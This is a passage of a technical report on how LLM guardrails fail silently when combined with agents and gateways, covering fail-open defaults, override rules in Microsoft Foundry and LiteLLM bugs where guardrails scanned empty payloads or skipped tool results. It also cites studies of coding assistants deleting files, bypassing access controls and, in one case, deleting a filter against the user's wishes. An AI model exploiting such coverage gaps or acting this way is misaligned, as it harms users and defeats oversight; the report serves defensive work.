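| Cloudflare, gateway addresses | Nothing | The gateway enforces the verdict |
| AWS, default mode | Earlier pieces that passed | The service applies the policy before sending the piece |
| Microsoft, asynchronous mode | Up to about 1,000 characters after the violation | The stream stops |
| Algolia | The whole answer | The application must replace the answer |
| Portkey | The whole answer | The application decides, if it receives the result |
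| Cloudflare, REST API | The whole answer | The gateway logs the result |
| TrueFoundry | The whole answer | No output check runs |

Tool calls are easier to handle than text, because a runtime can't do much with half a tool call. NVIDIA's engine for tool rails streams text to the user but holds each tool call until it is complete, then validates it. If the rail blocks the call, the application never receives it. Cisco's gateway also holds back streamed tool calls when set to block. TrueFoundry recommends turning streaming off for agent steps whose output leads to a tool call.

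### Checking input while the agent works

Vendors also check the user's input in parallel with the model to save time. Cloudflare estimates that its checks typically add half a second to each request. A task with 100 sequential tool calls needs 101 model calls, so the checks would add about 50 seconds. A parallel check adds little or no waiting time if it finishes before the model does.

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, input guardrails run in parallel with the agent by default. OpenAI warns that the agent may already have run tools by the time a guardrail detects a violation. Suppose a guardrail takes 2 seconds, the model takes 1 second to request `cancel_order`, and the cancellation takes 0.2 seconds. The order is cancelled after 1.2 seconds, and 0.8 seconds later the guardrail raises an error and stops the run. The log would correctly show that the guardrail caught the request, but the order would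 already have been cancelled.

Setting `runInParallel` to false makes the agent wait for the guardrail's result. In this example, that would prevent the cancellation but add 2 seconds to every harmless request. OpenAI recommends waiting when starting the agent would be too costly or risky. Its main samples set the option to false, but the default is true, so a developer who writes a guardrail from scratch and leaves the option out gets the faster, less safe behavior.

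OpenAI's guardrails library uses different terms again. Its "preflight" checks run before the model call, and its "input" checks run in parallel with it. A developer who wants to stop a request before it reaches the model has to choose preflight, even though the check is on the input.

TrueFoundry's gateway also validates input in parallel with the model request, and cancels the request if validation fails while the model is still working. Elsewhere on the same page, TrueFoundry states that input guardrails always run before the request goes to the model, which is true of guardrails that rewrite input, for instance to remove personal data, but contradicts its description of those that only validate. The risk is smaller than in OpenAI's SDK if the agent's tools also go through the gateway, because checks on tool arguments always finish before the tool runs. A slow input check then wastes some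 model output, but a dangerous call still has to pass a separate check.

### Which setting takes priority

In many systems, a developer can attach one guardrail to the model and another to the agent that uses it. Someone who thinks of safety in layers would probably expect both to run. WSO2's *Guardrails Overview* describes a gateway that runs the guardrails at every level, starting with the provider's.

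In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, a guardrail is a set of controls. Each control specifies a risk, the points at which to check for it and what to do if it is detected. The agent's guardrail fully replaces the model's, which Microsoft illustrates with controls for violent content.

| Where violence could appear | Model's guardrail | Agent's guardrail | What applies to the agent |
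|---|---|---|---|
| User input | High | Low | Low |
| Tool call | No control | No control | No scan |
| Tool response | No control | No control | No scan |
| Final output | High | Low | Low |

Microsoft explicitly says in its example that the model's guardrail does not catch violent content in a tool's response, even though the model receives that response as input.

The replacement rule is riskiest when someone adds a guardrail for a narrow purpose. By default, an agent inherits its model's guardrail. If a developer then gives the agent its own guardrail to check tool calls for personal data, any control that was only in the model's guardrail no longer applies. However, according to Microsoft's instructions for creating guardrails, most customers can change but not delete the controls for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm on user input and output. A new guardrail will therefore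 normally include those four, though perhaps not with the settings the model's owner chose.

Some controls, including spotlighting and groundedness, also have no effect on agents. Spotlighting marks text from outside sources so that the model is less likely to obey instructions in it, and groundedness tests whether an answer follows from its sources. A developer can add either to a guardrail and assign that guardrail to both a model and an agent, but the control will work only for the model. Since the agent's guardrail replaces the model's, putting spotlighting in the model's guardrail doesn't help the agent either. Microsoft lists this as a possible cause when an agent doesn't behave as its guardrail specifies. Guardrails for agents were still in preview when this documentation was written.

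There are good reasons to let the agent's setting override the model's. An agent that helps crime novelists needs a looser violence filter than a homework tutor, even if both use the same model. If all guardrails ran, the strictest would always determine what gets blocked, and the novelists' agent would need a separate copy of the model with its own settings. Running them all also adds false alarms. But it guarantees what most people would assume, that adding a guardrail can't remove protection.

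#### What "Low" and "High" mean

The agent in Microsoft's example could be stricter or more lenient than its model, depending on what Low and High mean, and Microsoft's documentation contradicts itself on this. The page with the example describes Low as flagging content "at low severity and above" but calls it the least restrictive setting. It describes High as flagging only the most severe content but calls it the most restrictive. Both labels contradict the descriptions, since a filter that flags more content is more restrictive. Microsoft's page on severity levels repeats the mistake.

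The descriptions themselves are consistent:

| Severity of the content | Setting: Low | Setting: Medium | Setting: High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Flags | Passes | Passes |
| Medium | Flags | Flags | Passes |
| High | Flags | Flags | Flags |

Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, written for the older version of Foundry, supports the descriptions over the labels. It calls filtering at low, medium and high severity the "strictest" configuration, and says the High setting lets low- and medium-severity content through. In the worked example, the agent's guardrail is therefore stricter than its model's on user input and the agent's replies, although a developer who trusted the labels would conclude the opposite. A moderately violent message would pass the model's guardrail but not the agent's.

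The confusion may come from two ways of naming the same scale. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, a question on Microsoft's support site, Mujtaba (2026) describes filters set to "Lowest blocking", meaning "High severity only". If the interface names settings by how much they block and the documentation names them by the severity at which blocking starts, "high" can mean either end of the scale. This is a guess from one user's post, but it would also explain why Microsoft's instructions tell developers to start with a restrictive configuration by choosing "higher severity thresholds" and then adjust downward. By the descriptions in the table, this would start with the most lenient setting and make it stricter.

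OpenAI's JavaScript documentation contains a similar reversal. Its first sample guardrail is supposed to block requests for help with math homework, but the code triggers it when a message is *not* homework. The version in *Guardrails and human review* has the correct condition. A developer would notice OpenAI's error quickly, because the guardrail would block almost every ordinary request. Microsoft's error is harder to notice, because a filter with the wrong threshold still blocks the most extreme content, which is probably what a developer would test first.

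### When a check cannot run

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the Azure OpenAI service fails open, meaning that a request completes without filtering if the content filter is down or can't finish in time. The response has status code 200, which normally means success, and an error message in the `content_filter_results` field.

| Outcome | Status code | `finish_reason` | Error in `content_filter_results` |
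|---|---|---|---|
| The answer passes the filter | 200 | `stop` or `length` | No |
| The filter blocks the prompt | 400 | None | No |
| The filter blocks the answer | 200 | `content_filter` | No |
| The filter does not run on the answer | 200 | `length` in Microsoft's example | Yes: "The contents are not filtered" |

An application that reads only the status code and `finish_reason` can't distinguish an unfiltered answer from one that passed. Microsoft advises developers to check for the error as well, which works if the application calls Azure directly. If a gateway translates the response into another provider's format, that format might have no field for the error, and the application couldn't detect that the filter hadn't run.

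As of 9 July 2026, Algolia's guardrails also fail open, letting content through whenever the model that classifies it is unavailable because of a timeout, an error or a rate limit. Developers who test an agent in Algolia's playground see an error message, but the message doesn't appear in production. Algolia lists an expired key, a wrong model name and an exceeded rate limit among the common causes of the error. Testing before launch will reveal a wrong model name, but not a key that expires after launch or a rate limit that the agent reaches only when it is busy.

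As of November 2025, OpenAI's guardrails library had a similar default, which OpenAI calls "fail-safe mode". If a guardrail can't run, the library reports no violation, just as it does for safe content. The stricter alternative, "fail-secure mode", raises an error. The name "fail-safe" could easily mislead, because many engineers would expect a fail-safe guardrail to block the content.

Developers can also create this behavior by accident. Strands Agents provides sample code for a trial guardrail that records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. If the check hits an error, the code prints a message and continues, which is right for a trial. If someone later adds blocking but keeps the same error handling, the guardrail will fail open.

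#### A misspelled name in NeMo

NeMo's tool rails fail closed, but they run only on the IORails engine. If a developer misspells a tool rail's name, NVIDIA's software treats the configuration as unsuitable for IORails and falls back to the standard engine, so the tool rails don't run. The application keeps working, and the only sign of the problem is a warning in the log.

IORails accepts a configuration only if it uses version 1.0 of NeMo's configuration language and contains only rails that the engine supports. So even without a typo, a developer could lose working tool rails by adding an unrelated rail that IORails doesn't support. The part of the configuration that covers tools would be unchanged.

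NVIDIA offers a good remedy, an option called `require_iorails` that makes the software raise an error instead of falling back. Microsoft handles a similar mistake more safely by default. An Azure application can name a guardrail in an individual request, and the service returns an error if no guardrail with that name exists.

IORails also reports outages well. Its tool rails run locally, but other rails may depend on an outside provider. If one of these rails can't complete its check because the provider is unreachable or has rejected the credentials, IORails still stops the request, but a non-streamed reply contains an internal error instead of the usual refusal. The application can then retry after an outage without also retrying requests that the policy forbids.

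### Whether to fail open

Vendors fail open mainly to keep applications available. Algolia wants to prevent a guardrail outage from disrupting the customer's agent, and TrueFoundry calls a mode that blocks violations but ignores guardrail errors the "safest default". The argument is stronger for agents than for chatbots, because agents make many more calls. Suppose a classifier is available 99.9% of the time and a task needs 101 checks. If outages are independent and there are no retries, the chance that at least one check can't run is 1 − 0.999¹⁰¹, or about 9.6%. A system that fails closed would interrupt nearly one such task in ten. Real outages tend to cluster, so fewer tasks would be affected, but the disruption would still be considerable.

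Short outages also do little harm to overall detection. If the classifier normally misses 10% of unsafe content and fails to run on a random 0.1% of it, the overall miss rate is

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.10 = 0.1009,

or 10.09% instead of 10%. Besides, a guardrail that keeps stopping the application may not stay on for long. Developers who lose patience with it can turn it off, as NVIDIA's own workaround for false alarms shows.

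The calculation assumes that outages are short, but they may not be if nothing alerts the developer. If the classifier's key expires and nobody notices for 3 days in a 30-day month, 10% of the content goes unchecked, assuming steady traffic, and the miss rate rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. If nobody ever notices, it rises to 100%. A system that fails closed would stop working as soon as the key expired, and someone would probably renew the key the same day. Failing open is much easier to defend when it triggers an alert, which a developer can set up using Azure's response field.

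An average miss rate also gives every mistake equal weight, even though deleting a database that may be impossible to restore is worse than letting a rude answer through during an outage. For agents doing authorized cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends blocking a sensitive action (failing closed) if its review times out or becomes unavailable. That seems right for any action that is hard to undo, because a delay usually does less harm than the damage would.

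A system can use more than one policy. Cloudflare lets developers set each category of harm to block or flag. If its classifier doesn't respond, the gateway blocks the request when at least one category is set to block, and otherwise lets it through unchecked. TrueFoundry recommends its strictest mode, which also blocks on errors, for compliance checks such as those on personal data. Neither arrangement by itself separates reversible actions from irreversible ones, but TrueFoundry's customers can attach guardrails to individual tools. They could let an agent keep searching the product catalogue during an outage while blocking its refund tool until the classifier is working again.

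## Studies of bug reports: how often the joints between parts fail

Documentation shows where a combination of parts could skip a check, but not how often combinations fail in practice. Public bug reports offer some evidence of that. Most open-source projects keep an issue tracker, a public list where users report problems and developers reply, and several research teams have sorted thousands of these reports by cause and symptom. Few of the reports concern guardrails, but they are still useful because guardrails connect to agents through the same kinds of joints as other parts do. A joint is a place where one part passes data or control to another.

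### Ordinary software

Reliability researchers described silent failures well before agents existed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) cites two examples from large computing services. Huang and colleagues (2017) wrote about "gray failures", in which a component works badly while the software that monitors it reports no problem. Gunawi and colleagues (2018) collected 101 reports of hardware that had slowed down without stopping, and some of these faults took hundreds of hours to diagnose.

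The closest comparable figures are for deep learning frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build and train neural networks. An expanded version of *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Modern LLM Agent Frameworks* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier figures for these libraries as a baseline. About 14.7% of the bugs involved an API (the set of functions and formats that a piece of software offers to other programs) that a developer had misused or that had changed. Of all the bugs, 51.4% caused a crash.

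### Agent frameworks

The original version of the study covers LangChain and CrewAI. Zhu and colleagues downloaded 2,773 issues, kept the 1,010 that maintainers had labeled as bugs and removed 12 that did not belong. Two researchers independently labeled 100 of the remaining 998, agreed on a set of categories and applied it to the rest. The most common cause was API misuse, at 33.0%, where a developer misunderstood how the framework runs tools, memory or other parts. API incompatibility was second, at 22.3%, where a change to the framework broke something that relied on its old behavior.

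Together, these two causes account for 55.3% of the reports. The expanded version covers 5,669 bug reports from five frameworks, and its comparison with deep learning uses a sample of 250 reports from each of four frameworks. The same two causes account for only 25.6% of that sample.

| Cause | 998 reports, two frameworks | 1,000 reports, four frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| API misuse | 33.0% | 13.6% |
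| API incompatibility | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Wrong configuration | 5.3% | 18.9% |
| Errors in encoding or decoding data | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Errors in parsing the model's output | No such category | 9.4% |
| Total | 65.9% | 64.5% |

The totals are almost equal, which suggests that much of the drop comes from relabeling. Passing the wrong model setting, for example, is API misuse under one scheme and framework misconfiguration under the other. The grouping is rough, though, and the two samples differ, so the close match may be partly coincidence. The finding that most reported bugs involve interfaces, configuration or data passing between parts seems more reliable than any single percentage.

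One category comes close to describing a skipped check. In these cases, the framework accepts a setting but ignores it, or fails to enforce a constraint, without reporting an error. Zhu and colleagues put only 4 of the 998 reports and 3.7% of the later sample in this category.

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that agent frameworks often fail silently, because 76% of the sampled bugs produced incorrect behavior and only 5.5% caused a crash. The numbers don't establish this, since incorrect behavior includes missing results, which a user would usually notice. *Dissecting Bug Triggers and Failure Modes in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) also reports far more crashes in some of the same frameworks, with 54% of bugs under "Crash/Error". It probably counts any error message, while Zhu and colleagues count only failures that stop the program from starting, running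 or doing its main job.

Zhang, Zhang and Tan studied 409 bugs from LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents, all reported by August 2025 and with a confirmed fix. Two researchers labeled the reports in batches and measured their agreement after each one, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They scored 0.68 in the first round and at least 0.89 from then on. Ordinary programming faults caused 52% of the bugs. Another 22% came from faults specific to agents, including 12% related to models, such as a mismatch in message structure between a framework and a model.

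The researchers excluded API misuse from these results because they were studying faults in the frameworks' own code, and calling a framework wrongly is a mistake in the application. They also summarize an earlier study of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Haystack, in which Xue and colleagues (2025) attributed 24.7% of bugs to API misuse and 38% to faulty logic. Crashes made up 31.8% of the symptoms in that study.

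Two of their other findings bear on safety components. One recurring symptom is that the framework ignores the user's configuration, which could presumably include a setting that turns on a guardrail. The layer that contains the models, the output parsers and the adapters between message formats had the most bugs, at 25%. Format mismatches are most likely to arise in this layer, but only 47% of its fixes came with a test, compared with 66% in the layer that coordinates agents.

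### Coding tools

Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, examined three finished products instead of frameworks: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. From 6,051 closed issues labeled as bugs, they removed duplicates, abandoned features and reports that turned out not to be defects. This left 3,864, of which 2,343 concern Claude Code. Two researchers screened the issues independently, with an agreement score of 0.82. Three researchers then developed the categories from 200 reports per tool.

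API, integration and configuration errors caused 37.3% of the bugs. A post on Daniel Vaughan's Codex blog divides this published total into 21.4% for API and integration errors and 15.9% for configuration and setup. By location, 37.6% of the bugs affected the part of the tool that handles tool calls, and 25% affected the part that runs commands. In one Codex report, for example, the model produced a patch for a file, but the tool displayed the patch without applying it.

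The blog post concludes that 88% of the bugs are not AI problems, but that figure is based on where the bugs appeared rather than what caused them. Model errors are scarce in the data partly because Zhang, Uddin and colleagues did not normally count a wrong answer from the model as a bug unless the tool produced it consistently. They also note that users rarely report such answers. API and integration errors made up about the same share of the bugs studied in Claude Code (21.1%) as in the other two tools combined (21.8%), although the post describes them as especially common in Claude Code, which had 495 of the 827 such errors.

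### When a particular response meets the surrounding code

Some bugs appear only when the model responds in a certain way and the runtime handles the response badly. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, looked for these in Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain and CrewAI. They automatically filtered 32,373 issues for bug reports that involved a model call and had enough discussion, which left 3,037. Two researchers read these and found 255 such bugs (8.4%). Both first labeled the same 5%, then divided the rest and discussed only uncertain or conflicting cases, so the labels depend more on individual judgment than those in the studies that measured agreement throughout.

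The most common symptom was a silent error (108 cases), in which the agent appeared to work normally but produced a wrong result. The others were crashes (71), visible error messages (34), endless retries (33) and hangs (9).

The researchers also classified the model behavior that triggered each bug. In 49 cases, the model's output was not in the format the runtime's parser required. One LangChain user connected an agent to Google's flan-t5-xl model. The parser required labeled lines stating the next action, but the model returned an ordinary greeting, and the program stopped with an error.

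| Project | Bugs | Unexpected layout | Silent errors | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82 | 7 (9%) | 56 (68%) | 2 (2%) |
| Gemini CLI | 90 | 3 (3%) | 33 (37%) | 23 (26%) |
| LangChain | 47 | 23 (49%) | 5 (11%) | 37 (79%) |
| CrewAI | 36 | 16 (44%) | 14 (39%) | 9 (25%) |

Layout conflicts make up 47% of the bugs in the two frameworks but only 6% in the two coding tools. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because OpenAI and Google design their tools and models together, while LangChain and CrewAI users combine a framework with whatever model they like. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that mixing parts from different makers causes format failures. The evidence is weakened, however, because LangChain's tracker goes back to the framework's early days, when models were worse at following a required layout, and because the researchers used a different minimum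 amount of discussion to select issues from each project.

The same model mistake also had different consequences in different runtimes. When a model called a real tool with unsuitable arguments, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases. Gemini CLI usually returned the error to the model, which led to endless retries in 13 of 29 cases. In CrewAI, 5 of 7 cases ended with a raw error message on the user's screen. Whether a builder notices a mismatch between two parts can therefore depend on a third part, such as the runtime, that did not cause it.

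Repairs stalled because it was unclear whether the runtime or the model should change. Developers merged a change to the runtime for 62 of the 255 bugs and blamed the model for 39. For the other 154, they took no clear position or did not respond. In one case, Codex overwrote a user's edits, and the user proposed that the runtime check whether a file had changed before applying a patch. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem needed a fix in the model.

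### Silent failures in one runtime

Wu's study follows a single system over time. The system connects OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that works through WhatsApp and Discord, to models from eight providers. It translates requests, filters tools and runs about 40 scheduled jobs, so it combines the roles of gateway and runtime. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator showed normal operation. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days.

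Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| Mechanism | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The operating system or another part of the environment behaved unexpectedly | 1 |
| The code relied on a false assumption about its surroundings | 4 |
| Some layer discarded the error or removed its cause | 5 |
| A model turned an error into a plausible but false message | 4 |
| Someone missed an operational step, or a diagnostic tool gave a misleading result | 8 |

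The most relevant case concerns the system's own checks, which test its code and configuration, not the content that passes through it. The program that ran them read each check's code from one field of a file, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. As with the guardrail in the Paris example, the program was reading the wrong place. For months, it ran an empty string for each of these checks and recorded a pass. Wu discovered the problem by deliberately violating a rule and seeing that the new check for it still passed.

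In another case, a summary counted checks with the result "fail" but ignored those with the result "error", so the system reported that every rule held even though some checks had not worked. In a third, a function searched three locations for a file it needed for filtering, but the deployed system kept the file somewhere else, so the function ran unfiltered for five days. It recorded this in a log that nobody read, and the tests passed because they used the same wrong file layout. Wu has since added a scan that checks that such functions search the correct location.

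The 13-hour incident is an especially clear composition failure because every component worked as designed. The agent finished a task and wrote a note in HEARTBEAT.md. The runtime reserves that file, and if it contains any text, the model must reply with a fixed acknowledgment when nothing needs attention. The gateway removes this acknowledgment from outgoing messages, so every user message received an empty reply. Wu fixed this by stopping the agent's file tools from writing to reserved files.

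In the longest incident, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days because the operating system was blocking access to the disk. It was also blocking the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned nothing, and this empty result was mistakenly recorded as normal in the diagnosis.

Wu estimates that people reading the system's output discovered about 70% of the failures. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and concluded that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, while checks added afterward would at least partly block 13 from recurring. The finding about the existing checks is weak evidence of how good they were, because Wu included only incidents that had gone unnoticed while the indicators were green, which excluded any problems the checks caught in time. Wu makes the same point about the unit tests.

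The evidence also comes from one system with one unusually attentive operator. Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped build the system, classified the incidents and wrote the paper together, with no independent reviewer. The study provides good evidence that these failures can happen in a system with 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks, but it cannot establish how common they are elsewhere.

### Safety incidents in coding assistants

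Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, looked for harm during ordinary, well-intentioned use. They collected 16,586 issues from 13 repositories, including Claude Code's. A vote among three language models narrowed these to 789 relevant issues, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures. An incident could receive several labels. The most common were breaking an explicit instruction (221 incidents, or 40.4%), destructive actions such as deleting files (134, or 24.5%) and getting around access controls (100, or 18.3%). The researchers rated 326 incidents high or critical in severity.

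Only 12 incidents (2.2%) were false alarms, in which the assistant treated a legitimate request as a policy violation. In one, an agent working on a username filter deleted the filter's code against the user's wishes because the filter had triggered the agent's own safety restrictions. Here one safeguard led to the removal of another, although it is unclear from the report whether the reaction came from a separate guardrail or from the model's training.

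The low number does not mean that false alarms are a minor problem for guardrails in general. Al Hasan and Biswas were looking for model failures, so they left out six agent frameworks whose trackers mostly contained API errors, interface bugs and local setup problems. Developers would be most likely to use those trackers to report trouble connecting a guardrail. A skipped check would also be hard to recognize in this data. If a permission check failed to run and the agent then deleted a directory, the user would report the deletion, and the researchers would probably label it a destructive action.

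### Where the studies agree

Most of the studies have a category that roughly corresponds to a failed joint, but the categories are not equivalent.

| Study | Sample | Nearest category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Bugs in three frameworks | API misuse | 24.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues, original version | 998 reports, two frameworks | API misuse and incompatibility | 55.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues, expanded version | 1,000 reports, four frameworks | API misuse and incompatibility | 25.6% |
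| Zhang, Zhang and Tan | 409 fixed bugs, five frameworks | Model-related faults | 12% |
| Zhang, Uddin and colleagues | 3,864 bugs, three coding tools | API and integration errors | 21.4% |
| Chen, Chen and colleagues | 3,037 discussed issues, four projects | Model output in an unexpected layout | 1.6% |

The lowest figure covers a much narrower category than the others. In the four studies that count API problems directly, these problems make up between about a fifth and just over half of reported bugs. Adding configuration errors raises the share to 37.3% for the coding tools and 44.5% in the expanded framework study. Joints therefore seem to be a major source of reported bugs in agent software, and probably a larger one than in deep learning libraries.

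In these studies, failures also tend to surface when the agent uses tools. In the expanded framework study, 92% of reports fall in the stage that includes planning, tool calls and memory. But that stage covers nearly everything an agent does, and Zhu and colleagues warn that a fault may originate earlier. The figures for the coding tools are more informative because they divide the work more finely.

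This agreement is weaker than it looks because the samples overlap. LangChain appears in all the framework studies and in the study by Chen, Chen and colleagues, and CrewAI appears in most of them. If LangChain has an unusual number of API problems, perhaps because it changes quickly and connects to many other products, that would affect several results at once.

### Why these are not rates of safety failure

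A figure such as 25.6% is a share of bug reports, not the share of agents with a faulty joint or the chance that a guardrail will fail. To calculate a failure rate, researchers would need to know how many agents were running and how often, which an issue tracker does not record. Researchers also usually remove duplicate reports, so a bug that affects one person can count as much as a bug that affects ten thousand. The share can also rise without any new failures at the joints if developers fix other kinds of bugs.

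Few of the reports are about safety components. Security bugs make up 1.7% of the coding-tool sample, and not all of those would involve a guardrail. The framework studies draw on the frameworks' own bug trackers. If NeMo Guardrails fails to inspect a tool result inside a LangChain agent, the user may report it to NVIDIA instead, and none of these studies would include the report.

Silent failures are especially likely to go unreported because someone has to notice a problem before reporting it. The builder of the Paris agent, for example, would have nothing to report. Suppose that 500 joints fail visibly and 500 fail silently, and that users report 20% of the visible failures and 2% of the silent ones. The tracker will then contain 100 reports of visible failures and 10 of silent ones, so silent failures will make up about 9% of the reports but 50% of the failures.

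How projects classify reports probably hides composition failures too. A maintainer can fairly reply that the software works as intended and the user connected it wrongly. Zhu and colleagues would keep such a report as API misuse if it still had the "bug" label. But Zhang, Uddin and colleagues removed reports caused by user misuse or configuration errors, and Zhang, Zhang and Tan kept only bugs that developers had fixed in the framework's own code.

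Even careful researchers disagree about how to label bugs until they settle on definitions. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,268 posts and code samples about bugs in agents. Its two annotators agreed only slightly at first, but their agreement scores reached 0.93 or higher after repeated discussion. Under their definitions, passing an argument of the wrong type is an "argument bug", but passing a wrong value of the right type is not. The high scores show that the annotators learned to apply the same definitions, but another team might choose different ones.

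Researchers who run agents themselves can avoid some of these problems because they know how many runs there were. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks, or 16.5%. This rate is for a particular set of security-focused tasks, and it counts security omissions in the agents' work that the usual tests did not detect. To get a comparable figure for skipped checks, someone would have to run assembled agents and record whether each guardrail received the content it was supposed to inspect.

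## Case reports of checks that were present but did not work

Case reports cannot provide that figure, because they cover only systems in which something went wrong. They do show that checks get skipped outside experiments, and some identify the line of code at fault. Open-source projects are overrepresented because anyone can read their fixes, while a company with a private gateway can fix the same fault without telling anyone. Most of the cases below come from LiteLLM, BerriAI's open-source gateway, but this is not evidence that it is less reliable than its competitors.

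### An empty payload in LiteLLM

LiteLLM accepts requests in several message formats, including OpenAI's Chat Completions and the newer Responses, and developers can attach guardrails from outside vendors. Many of the guardrail integrations share helper code that collects the text of a request. In mid-2026 the maintainers fixed that code, which had not been reading the structure of Responses requests. According to the release notes for LiteLLM *v1.91.3*, text guardrails had been "scanning an empty payload" on requests in that format.

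The two formats put the same content in different places:

| Content | Chat Completions | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| The user's question | `content` of a message, as plain text or as parts of the type `text` | A `message` item with parts of the type `input_text` |
| The model's earlier answer | `content` of a message | A `message` item with parts of the type `output_text` |
| A tool call | `tool_calls` of a message | A `function_call` item |
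| A tool result | `content` of a message with the role `tool` | A `function_call_output` item |

If the Paris agent had used the Responses format with one of the affected guardrails, its first request would have gone like this:

1. The runtime sends the question about the weather to the gateway.
2. The guardrail's integration calls the helper code to collect the text.
3. The helper code finds nothing that it recognizes and returns no text.
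4. The guardrail scans the empty payload and finds nothing to block.
5. The gateway forwards the complete question to the model.

LiteLLM's *v1.90.4* lists the guardrails that rely on the helper code: AIM, Lakera v2, Cato, Lasso, Repello, IBM, Azure Content Safety and LiteLLM's own secret detection for enterprise customers. A developer who ran both Lakera and Azure Content Safety on Responses requests would have had two classifiers from different companies that missed the same content, because both depended on the same few functions.

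This is a composition failure in an adapter. Even a test of the whole gateway would not have revealed it if the test used Chat Completions requests, which the guardrails read correctly.

The shared code also simplified the repair. After one change to the helper functions, every integration that uses them can inspect and redact text in the Responses items listed in the table. The maintainers released the change in versions 1.90.4 and 1.91.3, and NewReleases' *pypi litellm 1.93.0*, a copy of the project's change list, shows it in the main line of development.

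Some higher-numbered LiteLLM releases lack the fix. Version 1.91.2 does not include it, so a team that upgraded from 1.90.4, which does, would have lost the coverage again. Another vendor's requirements can also point developers to a release without the fix. Fiddler, which makes another guardrail for LiteLLM, gives 1.91.0 as the minimum LiteLLM version for its product. A developer who used Fiddler with Lakera could have met that requirement and still had a Lakera guardrail that read nothing on Responses requests.

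LiteLLM reports no harm from the fault and does not explain how anyone found it.

### When the coverage was lost

LiteLLM says the change "restores" coverage, which implies that the guardrails once worked on Responses requests. The change history supports this only in part. NewReleases lists guardrails for the Responses format as a new feature in the test version 1.78.4-nightly. NewReleases' *github BerriAI/litellm v1.79.0-nightly* lists another change that extended guardrails to Responses and several other formats through a single function. The gap was present in 1.90.3 and 1.91.2, the versions that the two patches corrected. No change that removed the coverage appears in these entries or among the guardrail changes in LiteLLM's *v1.90.0*.

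The Repello integration, one of the affected products, was new in version 1.90.0, so it either lost its coverage within the next three patch releases or never had any. The others may also never have had coverage. LiteLLM may have built Responses support for guardrails that use the unified function, while the eight on the list used older code that had never supported the format. LiteLLM's current documentation fits this explanation, because it describes Lakera v2 as running through a direct hook on the raw request. "Restores" would then be accurate for the gateway's guardrails in general but not for these eight.

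The date of the loss is therefore unknown, and some of the products may not have had a loss. This matters to a company that wants to know which of its past requests a guardrail inspected. The gap could have lasted a few patch releases or more than ten minor versions, and the only way to find out is to run the old versions with a known test phrase.

### Coverage after the repair

After the repair, the guardrails still did not fully cover the Responses format. LiteLLM's documentation page *Lakera AI* lists what the maintainers verified for Lakera v2 in version 1.110.3. On Responses requests, the guardrail read plain-string input and input messages with `input_text` parts. The page does not list tool results among the verified content, although according to the release notes for 1.91.3, guardrails would read them again. The page explicitly excludes calls to tools through the Model Context Protocol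 from the verified coverage.

The Responses format puts the developer's standing instructions in a separate field called `instructions`. LiteLLM adds this field to the text that Lakera inspects, but in the maintainers' test, a request whose only flagged text was in that field still reached the model provider. The maintainers describe blocking on that field as unverified. Lakera's check on the model's answers reads only ordinary Chat Completions answers, so an application that moved from Chat Completions to Responses would lose that check but keep the one on the user's text.

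A dated list of what a test confirmed is much more useful than a general statement that a guardrail "supports" a format, but few of the vendors' pages discussed earlier include one.

Similar gaps keep appearing in other integrations. The change list for 1.93.0 includes a fix that makes Google's Model Armor scan tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) lists another fix, in a development version of 4 December 2026, that makes the personal-data detector Presidio scan the arguments of earlier tool calls in a conversation. Both fixes concern tool calls, which many guardrail developers probably did not consider when they wrote their first versions for chatbots.

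### Tool results that a guardrail did not read

A failure in the LiteLLM gateway closely resembles the invented one of the Paris agent, in which a guardrail missed a tool result because it was inside a `user` message. Vendors can connect their own guardrails to LiteLLM through its Generic Guardrail API. For requests in Anthropic's format, the code behind this API collected text only from the `text` field of each block, but a tool result has its text in `content`. Anai-Guo (2026) pointed out in *fix(guardrails): scan Anthropic tool_result content blocks* that the code therefore skipped everything that tools returned, including files, database rows and responses from other services.

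Anai-Guo proposed an 18-line fix that also collected text from `content`. Greptile, an automated reviewer, confirmed that the new code found the right text but flagged a problem with guardrails that rewrite text instead of blocking it. LiteLLM has to put the rewritten text back into the request, and the code for that step still wrote to `text`.

Suppose that a tool returns a customer's phone number and the guardrail replaces it with a placeholder. The block would then have looked like this:

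| Field of the tool result | Before the guardrail | After the guardrail, with the first version of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| `content` | The phone number | The phone number |
| `text` | Absent | The placeholder |

The guardrail would have logged a successful redaction while the original number remained in the request. In one respect this is worse than the original gap, because a developer who checked the log would have found evidence that the guardrail was working. A guardrail that only blocks requests would have worked correctly with the same code.

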